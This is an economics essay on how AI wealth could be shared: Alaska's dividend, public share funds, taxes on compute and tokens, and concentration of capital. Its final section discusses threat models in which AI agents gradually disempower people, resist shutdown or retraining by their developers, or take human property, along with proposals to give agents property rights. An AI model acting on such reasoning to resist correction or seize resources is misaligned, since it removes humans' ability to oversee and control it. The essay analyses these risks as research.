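Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the 2026 payment, which the legislature set at $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) studied whether the dividend led people to stop working. Everyone in Alaska receives it, so they compared the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that closely matched Alaska between 1977 and 1981. For employment, this average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

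From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with jobs averaged 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in its synthetic counterpart. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher, so the dividend did not cause a large fall in employment but may have caused a small one. Jones and Marinescu ran 1,836 comparisons using other states or starting years, and about 94% of them produced a larger difference than Alaska's.

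Part-time work did rise, by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, with the clearest increase among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, and others may have taken part-time jobs instead of not working. This finding is less secure than the one on employment, because it narrowly lost statistical significance when Jones and Marinescu used the same mix of states for both measures.

They suspect that two effects roughly cancelled out. Research on lottery winners implies that the extra income should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points, while estimates of how spending creates local jobs imply a gain of about 1.0. In line with this, people seem to have worked less in industries that sell outside Alaska, but hardly any less in those that depend on local customers, such as shops and restaurants.

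The effect of Alaska's dividend on poverty is clearer. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) compared poverty with and without the payments, using census records from 1990 onwards, corrected for dividends that families had not reported for their children. The dividend reduced the number of poor Alaskans by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous people, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to under 22%. Without it, as many as 15% of children would have been poor in some years, instead of 10%.

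The dividend kept about 25,000 people out of poverty in 2015, when the payment was unusually high at $2,072, according to an earlier version of this work described in *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (Saport, 2017). Berman finds that the effect has weakened since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with inflation. The dividend reduced the Gini coefficient by only 0.02, which is unsurprising because rich and poor receive the same amount.

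These findings don't help much in predicting what would happen if a payment had to replace wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, or about $35,000 for every person in the country. A payment of $1,000 is less than 3% of that. In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (White, 2026), a financial adviser suggests spending a third of the money, saving a third and splurging with the rest, which would be poor advice for a salary that has to cover living expenses.

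The poverty results also depend on the size of the payment. The federal poverty line for a family of four is about $33,000. Four payments of $1,200 would lift a family that earns $29,000 above that line, but would leave a family that has lost all its earnings with $4,800. Jones and Marinescu consider whether the dividend was too small to affect employment, and point out that an average family received about $3,900 a year. That is enough to matter to a family, but few people could quit a job for it.

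Alaskans also don't pay for their dividend out of their wages. Replacing a tenth of American wages would cost $1.2 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 5% of its value annually would need to hold $24 trillion to cover that, more than three times Sanders's estimate for his fund. Diamandis calculates that the first 5% of Anthropic's shares and Elon Musk's gift of SpaceX shares to American children would together cover about two days of the country's pay.

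In 2011, Iran began paying households something closer to a replacement income, equal to 29% of median family income, to make up for cuts in energy subsidies. Inflation soon eroded the payment's value, as Berman (2018) notes. But Iran raised energy prices at the same time and was under sanctions, so its experience is also a poor guide to a rich country where AI is making goods cheaper.

### Public research and other goals

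A government could ask for the agents' work instead of their earnings. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued in an April policy paper that access to AI should be as fundamental to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity. That would make AI one of the free services. A narrower option is to reserve some computing power or agent time for research that companies neglect because it is unprofitable, such as work on diseases that mainly affect poor people.

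So far such offers have been small. OpenAI set aside up to $1 million in model credits for outside research on economic policy, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects in August. At the Anthropic prices quoted earlier, $1 million would pay for the output of about a dozen repeats of the 1,000-agent Fermat proof.

A fixed share of capacity would grow with the company, unlike a fixed sum of money. A 5% share of a data centre with 100,000 chips would give researchers 5,000 chips. Chile has a similar arrangement for astronomy. Foreign observatories build telescopes there for the clear skies, and Chilean astronomers get about 10% of the observing time. A country with cheap electricity could ask companies that want to build data centres there for a share of the computing capacity.

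A research council would usually do better with cash than with reserved capacity, because it could rent whatever was cheapest. Reserved capacity is worth more when chips are scarce or when a developer keeps its best model for itself. An agreement to reserve capacity would have to specify which models and hours it covers, or researchers might get an older model at off-peak hours.

Owners could also give the companies goals such as safety or worker welfare. They can supervise one such goal fairly easily, but with several, a manager can defend almost any decision. Suppose a public fund that controls an AI company must pursue safety, jobs, low prices and a good dividend. The company's managers can cite safety if they delay a model for six months, low prices and the dividend if they release it early, and the dividend again if they dismiss half the staff. Each decision serves at least one goal,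 so nobody can show that the managers failed. Sanders's commission would have five goals and no ranking among them.

Fixed weights would help, but they let a company offset one kind of harm with an unrelated good deed. Syed and colleagues' levy has nine adjustments, ranging from market power to training. The delivery firm's 5.6-point charge for displacing 70 people shrinks to 0.6 points once the firm gets credit for retraining and safer driving. It therefore pays only $3,000 a month more than the basic levy, or about $43 a month for each lost job.

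A clearer arrangement would give managers one main goal and a few limits they may not trade away. For example, they might have to earn as much as possible for the fund while releasing nothing that fails a safety test and reserving 5% of computing power for research. An auditor could check both limits without guessing the managers' intentions.

### Who counts as the public

Who receives the gains affects people's payments more than the choice between cash and shares. Suppose a fund pays out $350 billion a year, the dividend on Sanders's $7 trillion. Suppose also that Americans wrote 40% of the material that trained the models, and that a country of 50 million people without a frontier developer wrote 0.05%. Both percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

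| Who counts | Each American | Each person in the other country | The other country's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the host country | $1,030 | Nothing | Nothing |
| People whose material trained the models | $412 | $3.50 | $175 million |
| Everyone in the world | $42 | $42 | $2.1 billion |

The argument for paying only citizens of the host country is mostly practical. Their government can tax the companies, and their votes keep the payments going. Citizens' taxes also helped pay for the universities, courts and power grids that the companies use.

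Paying people for the material used in training would favour countries whose people write a lot online in widely used languages, although it sounds fairer to people abroad. A farmer who has never used the internet contributed nothing to the training data but may still lose export income to automation. It would also be hard to decide how to treat the work of dead authors, who wrote much of the most valuable material.

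*Most of the world's wealth belongs to all of us* (Otchere, 2026) avoids this problem by treating knowledge as a collective inheritance and concluding that everyone should share the wealth it produces. If Euclid and Newton have no particular heirs, an American has no better claim to the value of their work than a Kenyan does. This position is more consistent than Sanders's, but both face the difficulty of separating the companies' contribution from everyone else's.

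Equal payments to everyone in the world would be small. If the same $350 billion went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive $500 a year, which would change many of their lives. But American voters would have to give up their entire $1,030, and past generosity gives little reason to expect that. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in aid. It also points out that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not oblige it to share its profits.

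It is easier to imagine a compromise in which the fund sends a tenth of its income abroad, much as Forethought's plan reserves a tenth of its shares for other countries. Each American would still get about $930, and each person in extreme poverty would get $50. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a multilateral fund could hold shares and pay the dividends internationally, which would spare poorer countries a yearly fight over another country's aid budget.

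Countries without AI developers could also receive computing power or cheap access to models. This would help them build their own industries, but many people lack the electricity, internet connections and devices to benefit. Many may also be unable to afford the models. In early 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens on a leading model cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Models of that quality have since become much cheaper, but the newest ones still cost more than that. Dennis and colleagues also warn that access to powerful models could help attackers, and that a donor could threaten to withdraw access to get its way on other matters.

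Some countries can buy a stake in the AI industry instead of waiting to be given one. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal for a British AI Bond, which would invest in the industry and spread the returns across the country. The investment would tend to gain value when AI was taking people's jobs. But a country of 50 million people would need $5 billion to invest $100 per person, and it could lose most of that if the shares collapsed. The approach therefore suits a rich country like Britain better than a poorer one like Ethiopia.

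Syed and colleagues offer poorer countries a way to collect money without investing any. They would divide a company's taxable automated income among countries according to each country's share of its usage, revenue, users and physical operations. Suppose a company has $10 billion of such income, and a country accounts for 2% of its usage, revenue and users but none of its physical operations. If all four factors count equally, the country could tax 1.5% of the income, or $150 million. At the delivery firm's rate of 12.6%, it would collect about $19 million. Countries with many users and little money would want users to count for more, while the United States would want them to count for less.

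## How concentrated AI wealth will be, and whether a claim can reach it

A country that has the right to tax AI income collects little if competition has already eliminated the profit. It may also collect too little if a few owners' fortunes grow faster than any tax reduces them. Economists have argued for both outcomes, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question.

### Compounding without a brake

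In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can replace labour, ownership will concentrate indefinitely unless governments intervene. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings.

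Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As owners bought more equipment, each new machine earned less, just as a third hammer adds little for a carpenter with two hands. Workers became more valuable and their wages rose, which helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. If robots needed no operators, owners could keep adding them without running short of workers, and capital's share would rise towards 100%.

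Capital is distributed far less equally than wages. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. The poorer half's main asset is often a house, which doesn't help build robots or data centres. Many of the fastest-growing companies also stay private for years, during which only founders, staff and large investors can own them. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

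Even so, inequality would settle at some high level if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses. Concentration keeps increasing only if some owners persistently save more or earn more than others.

Suppose one owner holds 10% of all AI capital, which grows by 40% a year, while everyone else's grows by 20%. After *n* years the owner's share is:

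0.1 × 1.4^*n* / (0.1 × 1.4^*n* + 0.9 × 1.2^*n*)

The owner's share of capital is about 34% after ten years, 71% after twenty and 92% after thirty. After twenty years, the others have 38 times as much capital as they started with, and the owner has 837 times as much. The owner doesn't need any special skill, because the result is the same if everyone earns 40% but the others spend half their returns.

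Trammell and Patel conclude that governments need a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. The example shows why a flat tax would not be enough. If the government took half of everyone's growth and spent it, the owner whose wealth grows faster would still hold a 39% share after twenty years. To keep that share at 10%, the government would have to take half of that owner's growth and nothing from the others.

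### How long could the gap last?

The result is very sensitive to the gap in growth rates. If the owner's capital grew by 25% a year instead of 40%, its share of AI capital would still double to 20% over twenty years, but the owner would not control the industry.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, argues against the idea that workers' share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either people must be useless at every task compared with machines, or capital must grow forever. Capital grows forever only if the next machine always earns enough to cover its loss in value and the return savers require. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the next machine must always earn at least 33% of its price each year. A shortage of land or energy could push earnings below that level, as could customers having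 little use for more chips. Capital's share of income might then stop rising at 70% or 80%.

This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but society could still be very unequal. If owners took 70% of all income and a small group held most of the capital, wages would reduce the inequality but not eliminate it. Obsolescence is probably a greater threat to the owner in the example, because a developer whose models fall behind a rival's will not earn 40% for twenty years.

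The blogger Scott Alexander answered an earlier version of the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He argued that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return and inequality stops growing. Trammell and Patel would reply that people would still save different amounts, and that some investments would still be open only to the rich. Alexander also expects voters to be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats than with today's entrepreneurs. That is a reasonable hope while voters still control the government.

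Families also divide fortunes among their children, but Alexander doubts this would matter much. In the example, the faster owner's capital would grow 47 times as much as everyone else's over a 25-year generation, so splitting it among four heirs would barely interrupt the trend.

### Why headquarters may own more

AI may also change which companies own the shops, vehicles and equipment that people now manage locally. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather everything that people know about their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for local control by turning what a shop manager knows into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters use far more data at once.

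Their model compares a chain that owns all its cafés with one in which each manager owns a café. Managers work harder at learning local tastes if they own the business, because they can keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with headquarters. A central owner can coordinate the cafés better. If a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can handle information from *K* of them, central ownership certainly produces more when:

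λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which headquarters' coordination of the cafés multiplies the value of an extra hour of effort, and α is the value of a manager's effort alone as a fraction of its value with headquarters' help. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can follow only 50 cafés, λ must exceed 2.4. If AI lets it follow all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2.

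Local owners keep their advantage where knowledge is rare or hard to record, or where a decision can't wait for a distant computer. Competition law can block mergers, and rules that let customers move their data can help small rivals. People may also insist on a human judge or doctor. Copying can also help local owners, because an independent café that rents the same agents as a chain gets much of the chain's expertise without selling to the chain.

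The evidence for centralisation mostly comes from older technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to schedule when its shops mixed dough and handed out free samples. Single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007, as national chains spread. These cases make it plausible that AI will lead to centralisation too, but a large company need not be owned by a few rich people. Pension funds could hold most of the shares in a chain that runs every café in the country.

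### Large revenues and larger losses

AI developers don't yet earn anything like the profits that would let an owner's capital grow by 40% a year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, so it lost roughly $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. The quarter before, it lost $1.50 per dollar, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

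Anthropic is losing money too. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts its net loss for the first nine months of the year at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to its financing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界.

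Prices are also falling. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) quotes a critic of token taxes who estimates that token prices fall roughly two-hundredfold a year. That is a high estimate, but even a tenfold yearly fall would cut the insurance broker's $2,400 bill to $24 in two years. Open models are only some months behind, so a developer can charge a high price for a new ability only until a free model acquires it.

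Competition may not always eliminate profits, even though developers are losing money now. A developer can earn a good margin on today's model and still make a loss by spending more than that on training the next one. Lower prices can also increase demand enough to raise total profits. Investors clearly expect profits to come. At 25 times yearly earnings, the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI hopes for implies profits of $50 billion a year. Wossnig says the leading developers don't expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030.

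The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against large profits from older models, which customers can easily replace. They are weaker evidence about a developer that gets far enough ahead to keep its lead, especially if its agents do most of the work of building the next model.

### Who ends up with the gains

Much of the developers' income goes to their suppliers. AP reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take in $68 billion over that period. If chips stay scarce, chipmakers and data centre operators could earn more from AI than the developers do.

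Customers could gain even more. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the profits from a new technology usually go to the owners of whatever people use with it. People who bought and sold goods gained more from railways than railway owners did. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

| Who gains most | How the gains appear | What a claim on developers' profits collects | What would reach the gains |
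|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High margins on the newest models | A large part | A profits tax or shares |
| Chip makers and data centres | High prices for chips and computing time | Little | A profits tax or shares that cover suppliers |
| Users | Lower prices, and higher profits in other industries | Almost nothing | Sales taxes and ordinary company taxes |
| Landowners | Dearer sites, electricity and minerals | Almost nothing | Taxes on land and natural resources |

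Suppose AI creates $1 trillion of gains a year and the public has a 10% claim on developers' profits. If developers keep half the gains, the claim pays $50 billion. If competition leaves them with only 5%, it pays $5 billion. Most of the money developers lose to competition goes to their customers. This may do little for a clerk who lost a job to the broker's AI agents, since cheaper claims processing doesn't replace a salary.

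This is a reason to make a claim broad. The Sanders bill covers chips, data centres and robotics as well as models, so it would still collect something if suppliers earned the profits. A windfall clause would reach a chip maker only if that company had signed one. Neither the bill nor a windfall clause would reach the gains if they were spread across millions of businesses that each saved a little money.

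Land is harder to hide or move than anything else in the table, so it is a good thing to tax. But excluding valuable city sites, land and other natural resources account for only about 5% of world income. Taxing all of that income at 100% would raise about $6 trillion a year.

### Taxing profits, computing power and tokens

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return, which is the least that investors will accept for their money and the risk, from economic rent, which is any return above that. A government could take most of the rent without stopping a worthwhile investment, but taxing the normal return would reduce investment.

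The two are hard to tell apart in a risky industry. Imagine an investor who puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail and the tenth pays back $15 billion, so the investor gains $5 billion overall. A government that looked only at the winner would see a profit of $14 billion. If it took half of that, the investor would be left with $8 billion after investing $10 billion, and would not try again. The tax has to give relief for losses on the nine failures, which few governments do fully.

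Korinek and Lockwood expect the best tax to change as AI advances. They favour taxing consumption while people still do most of it. A 25% sales tax takes a fifth of whatever an owner spends, whether the money came from wages, shares or luck, and it doesn't penalise saving. But the owner in the compounding example spends almost nothing, so a sales tax would barely slow the growth of that fortune.

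They have a different answer for an economy in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest most of the output. Governments would then have to tax AI capital itself, and decide how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals how much less people value income that arrives a year later, which economists often put at about 4%. If $10 trillion of AI capital grew to $12 trillion in a year, the government would take $480 billion and leave $11.52 trillion to grow. Under another common assumption about how people trade present income for future income, the rate would be about 11%, or $1.3 trillion.

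The form of the tax matters as much as its rate:

| Claim | Effect on investment | What may move |
|---|---|---|
| Profits above the normal return | Small, if losses count | The country where a company reports its profits |
| Computing power | Makes every new data centre less worthwhile | The next data centre |
| Tokens that businesses use | Makes automated production dearer | Work, to foreign or privately run models |
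| Tokens that consumers buy | Small, like a sales tax | Some customers, to foreign models |
| Public shares bought at market price | Small | Very little |
| Public shares taken without payment | Larger, if investors expect it to happen again | New companies and new funding |

A tax on computing power is easy to collect from a data centre, but the owner can escape it over time by buying replacement chips in another country, without moving the existing ones. Chips lose perhaps 30% of their value a year, so only about a third of the original value is left after three years, and by then most of the business will have moved. Korinek and Lockwood would reserve such taxes mainly for the later economy in which AI capital absorbs most of the output.

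Token taxes have a different flaw, which is that a token has no fixed value. A tax of $4 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $40. If the price falls to $4, the same tax doubles it. Developers could also reduce the token count by changing how their software divides text. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses and tax the final customer instead, so the broker would pay no tax on its $2,400 bill.

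Albrecht objects more broadly in Economic Forces that taxing capital lowers wages. If savers insist on 4% after tax, an investment taxed at 50% must earn 8% before tax. People will build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines will earn less. An agreement among all countries would stop capital from moving to avoid the tax, but it could not make people save. This is a strong argument against heavy taxes on ordinary investment while most people still live on wages. It is weaker against a tax on rent, and weaker still once wages have mostly gone.

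### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

In Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy, which taxes work depends on where the AI's owners live. The model has 2,000 households, businesses, a government and a foreign owner, and runs for 600 periods. Every payment goes to someone else in the model, so the accounts always balance. Some households persistently earn better returns than others, which produces a realistic spread of wealth.

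Robots in the model earn only a competitive return. The AI's owner charges businesses a licence fee, set at a quarter of the value of cognitive work, or about 13% of the country's output. In a country that imports its AI, such as Britain, that fee goes abroad each year, and businesses deduct it from their taxable profits. The foreign owner uses the money to buy British assets.

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue, as % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
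|---|---|---|
| None of the new taxes | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI value earned in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax does little because robots earn little beyond their cost. Moving the AI's servers abroad doesn't change the levy, since the customers are still in Britain. But the owner can book the sale through a company in a low-tax country. In a model run that combines several taxes, when this is easy to do, revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3% and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%.

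If the owners live at home, as in the United States, the fee stays in the country and foreign ownership doesn't rise, but inequality does. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.60, compared with 0.54 in the importing country, which looks more equal only because its richest owners live abroad. A 5% wealth tax brings the American figure down to about 0.54, but Britain could not collect the same tax from an owner in San Francisco.

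So the British government should care most about taxing AI sales inside Britain, and the American government about taxing rich residents. That conclusion is more useful than the exact percentages, because Wossnig chose the size of the fee instead of estimating it. The ownership figures also assume that foreign owners spend their fees on British assets. If they took all their fees as goods instead, they would end up owning none of Britain's capital, but Britain's output would fall to about 70% of its original level. A 30% tax on licence fees would exceed the limits in most tax treaties.

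Taxes can also reduce output in the model. When developers respond to lower earnings by supplying less AI, output settles at about 78% of the untaxed level. Revenue still rises with every increase in the levy up to 40%, but Wossnig capped the damage in each period, so a higher rate might raise less in reality.

Competition from open-weight models is an alternative. In the simulation, full competition eliminates the licence fee and reduces foreign ownership from 69% to zero, but the government then has nothing extra to tax. Britain might reasonably accept that tradeoff, while the United States would find it harder to accept because cheap open models would ruin some of its most valuable companies.

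### The Sanders bill and new investment

A Hoover Institution critique argues that the Sanders bill, which would take half the shares of large AI companies, may lead founders or investors to do less or go elsewhere. Norway's fund grew from oil that was already in the ground, but AI companies are valuable only as long as people keep improving their products.

Another objection in the critique is that politicians probably would not leave the fund alone. Congress designed Social Security in 1935 to build up a large reserve, then mostly abandoned that plan within four years. Canada's national pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion, is better protected. Its board, not politicians, chooses the managers, and changing its founding law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Norway's fund is also well run, but its parliament still argues about which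 companies the fund should exclude.

Sanders answers the charge of confiscation by arguing that the public helped create the models and deserves a share, but this does not address the worry about investment. Korinek and Lockwood, who wrote before the bill appeared, offer a better economic defence of public shares in general. A fund earns little if AI disappoints and a great deal if it succeeds, which is when taxes on wages would bring in less. Unlike a yearly tax on capital, it can do this without lowering the return on each new investment.

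But they describe funds that use tax revenue to buy shares. They consider a surprise levy on existing capital impractical because investors would fear another one. Taking half of a company's shares without payment is much closer to such a levy than to buying them.

The bill's matching rule for later share sales would also discourage new projects. For example, a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the public, might sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. Private shareholders, including the new investors, would together gain only half of the data centre's value, and the new investors would need $10 billion of that to get their money back. The earlier private shareholders would therefore gain only if the data centre were worth more than $20 billion, twice its cost.

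A company that paid for the data centre out of its own earnings would avoid this problem, because the public would bear half the cost. But companies that lose money depend on outside investors. Congress could fix this by dropping the matching rule for shares sold at a fair price. The public's stake would then fall from 50% to 47.6% in this case, but the company could still afford to build.

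## Whether legal ownership keeps control once agents do the work

When a company gives the public half its shares, it changes an entry in a register. That entry has value because a court would order the company to pay any dividend it owed, police would enforce the order, and the company's staff would obey it. Worldwide share ownership, a windfall clause and a citizens' fund all depend on courts, police and staff doing this, and agents may come to do most of that work.

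People disagree about whether legal owners will keep control once agents do the work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI will entrench those who already have power and weaken society's reasons to care about everyone else. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that OpenAI shares will buy moons, and doubts that property rights would survive. A commenter replies that AI systems might keep following their instructions and national law, as a good remote worker would, and leave existing property in place. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes that AI does not seize all physical capital. If it did, it would set people's incomes, perhaps at zero, and no policy for sharing wealth would matter.

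Sceptics also describe a less dramatic way to lose control than open seizure, in which owners keep everything they own but their influence shrinks.

### What happened to the landowners

Before industrialisation, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in much of Europe and dominated its politics. They were well placed to own the factories and railways that came next, but within two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence. Sceptics expect the same to happen to people who own everything at the start of an AI economy.

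One reason is that capital changed form. Farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth around 1700 and is a tiny part of it now. Landowners knew about farm rents, but the high returns were in steel mills and railways. A modern saver's index fund could similarly miss the fastest growth because it mostly holds established companies.

Landowners also found it harder to charge factory owners what the land was worth to the factory. A landlord could predict a tenant farmer's harvest and take most of the surplus as rent, but a cotton mill's profits were less predictable, so the mill owner kept more of them.

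Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose AI capital keeps doubling, and with each doubling newcomers gain a fraction *f* of what the present owners would otherwise hold. After *n* doublings, the original owners' share is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is 10%, their share falls to 35% after ten doublings, although they are 357 times as rich as when they started. They could live very well while someone else decides what the economy is used for.

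The landowners lost ground to industrialists, who were also people. If agents can't hold property, today's shareholders will likewise mostly lose ground to other people, such as the founders of new companies. Humanity as a whole loses ground only if agents build up wealth of their own, or if people own companies they no longer influence. So the landowners' example is a better argument against letting agents accumulate property than against human ownership in general.

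Legal ownership also protected the landowners' wealth where courts kept enforcing it, but it did much less to protect their political dominance. British peers lost their veto over legislation in 1911, while the family of the dukes of Westminster still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, which it acquired in 1677. Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917 because the state turned against them.

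The comparison would also fail if owners had reliably loyal agents. A landowner whose managers understood steelmaking and worked only to enrich him would probably have profited greatly from the Industrial Revolution.

### Courts and police that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to the state. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and governments have depended on taxes from the people who earn them. Governments have also needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. If AI did this work, a government would lose much of its practical reason to keep ordinary people content. A judge might still rule for small shareholders against the country's largest taxpayer, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring the ruling.

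Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen without any agent plotting it, as companies and governments hand over one task at a time because AI does it better or more cheaply.

Sharing the wealth could even weaken people's position. Citizens who live on a dividend have no wages to tax and no labour to withhold, while the state can threaten to stop their payments. A public fund might solve the economic problem by making everyone more dependent on the government.

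Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose power include plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss but none that slows it. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as many Swedes did even against the weakened version of the wage-earner funds. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but less reason to expect them to win, because a strike achieves little when machines do the work.

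*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts dependence on AI, or temporary delegation to it, as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. The world of 2026 is nowhere near that point, since developers can still shut their models down. *How to Count AIs* similarly answers that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. But somebody has to carry out what voters decide, so that answer assumes part of what the sceptics dispute.

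### Why pensioners and heirs keep their property

Many people already own things without producing much. A baby can inherit a block of flats, and the tenants will pay rent to a trustee. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel points out that an American on a six-figure salary hands roughly 20% of it to old people, some of them millionaires. Few workers would give that much voluntarily, but they pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, though they might reconsider at a rate of 99%. Patel hopes that agents will support humans for much the same reason.

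The comparison is weakened by the fact that workers share an interest with pensioners because they expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas no agent will ever become a human. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggests that fear of further seizures could take the place of that shared interest. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next and stop investing. When the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80%, although the civil war must account for some of that.

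Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, concludes that agents should earn wages and own property, because they would then have a reason to uphold property law even if humans did nothing but collect rents.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan asks why agents wouldn't protect everyone useful and take from everyone else. Assadi answers that better models will eventually make today's useful agents obsolete too, so an agent that expected to live off its savings would not want a rule that idle owners lose everything. This argument works only if old agents keep their savings after newer ones replace them. It also fails if developers can keep upgrading an old agent, because that agent would never have to become idle.

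Assadi admits that the argument fails if one AI pulls far ahead of all the others, or if agents coordinate so well that they can take humans' property without endangering their own. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software alone at 5% to 10%. That estimate dates from around the start of 2026, before Claude began to lead much of Anthropic's research, and it now looks low.

By the 1830s, many Cherokee had taken up settled farming, and the Cherokee Nation had treaties with the United States and a favourable 1832 Supreme Court ruling. The government expelled most of them anyway. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans by giving other tribes less reason to trust US promises. But white landowners did not conclude that they would be expelled next. Agents might distinguish just as easily between humans' property rights and their own.

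The fear of being next also does little to prevent gradual losses under laws that apply to everyone. Suppose a couple own a house on land that a data-centre company would rent for $60,000 a year. A tax of half the land's rental value would cost them $30,000 a year, and they might have to sell even though every court had respected their title.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade would give agents a different reason to keep the peace. Under present law, an agent whose goals differ from its developer's can expect the developer to shut it down or retrain it, so it has little to lose by resisting. Each side does best by attacking first, even though both would gain from peace. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue the winner. But if agents could own property and enforce ordinary contracts, millions of small deals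 would make peace worth more than victory. They call these rights "not a panacea", and their argument holds only if people have something that agents want to buy.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows with a bargaining model how that condition could fail. Let *x* be the share of all resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. Let *i* be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without people, and *c* the damage people could do if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of the same output. An AI that did not care about people would agree to leave them better off than before only if:

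*x* < (1 − *i*) + *c*

If AI made resources ten times as productive in people's hands, people would need only a tenth of them, so *x* would be 0.1. As long as AI could produce only 80% of its output without people, their help would be worth 20%, and both sides could gain from a deal. Once AI could produce 95% alone, people's help would be worth only 5%, and to get their tenth they would have to be able to destroy more than another 5%. Even when the condition holds, an AI with enough bargaining power could insist on giving them less than a tenth.

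When an AI needs no help and is not at risk of damage, people depend on its alignment, meaning the weight it gives to their interests. Mohseni adds that a law that still bound such an AI would need an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people's property would depend on that AI's alignment instead.

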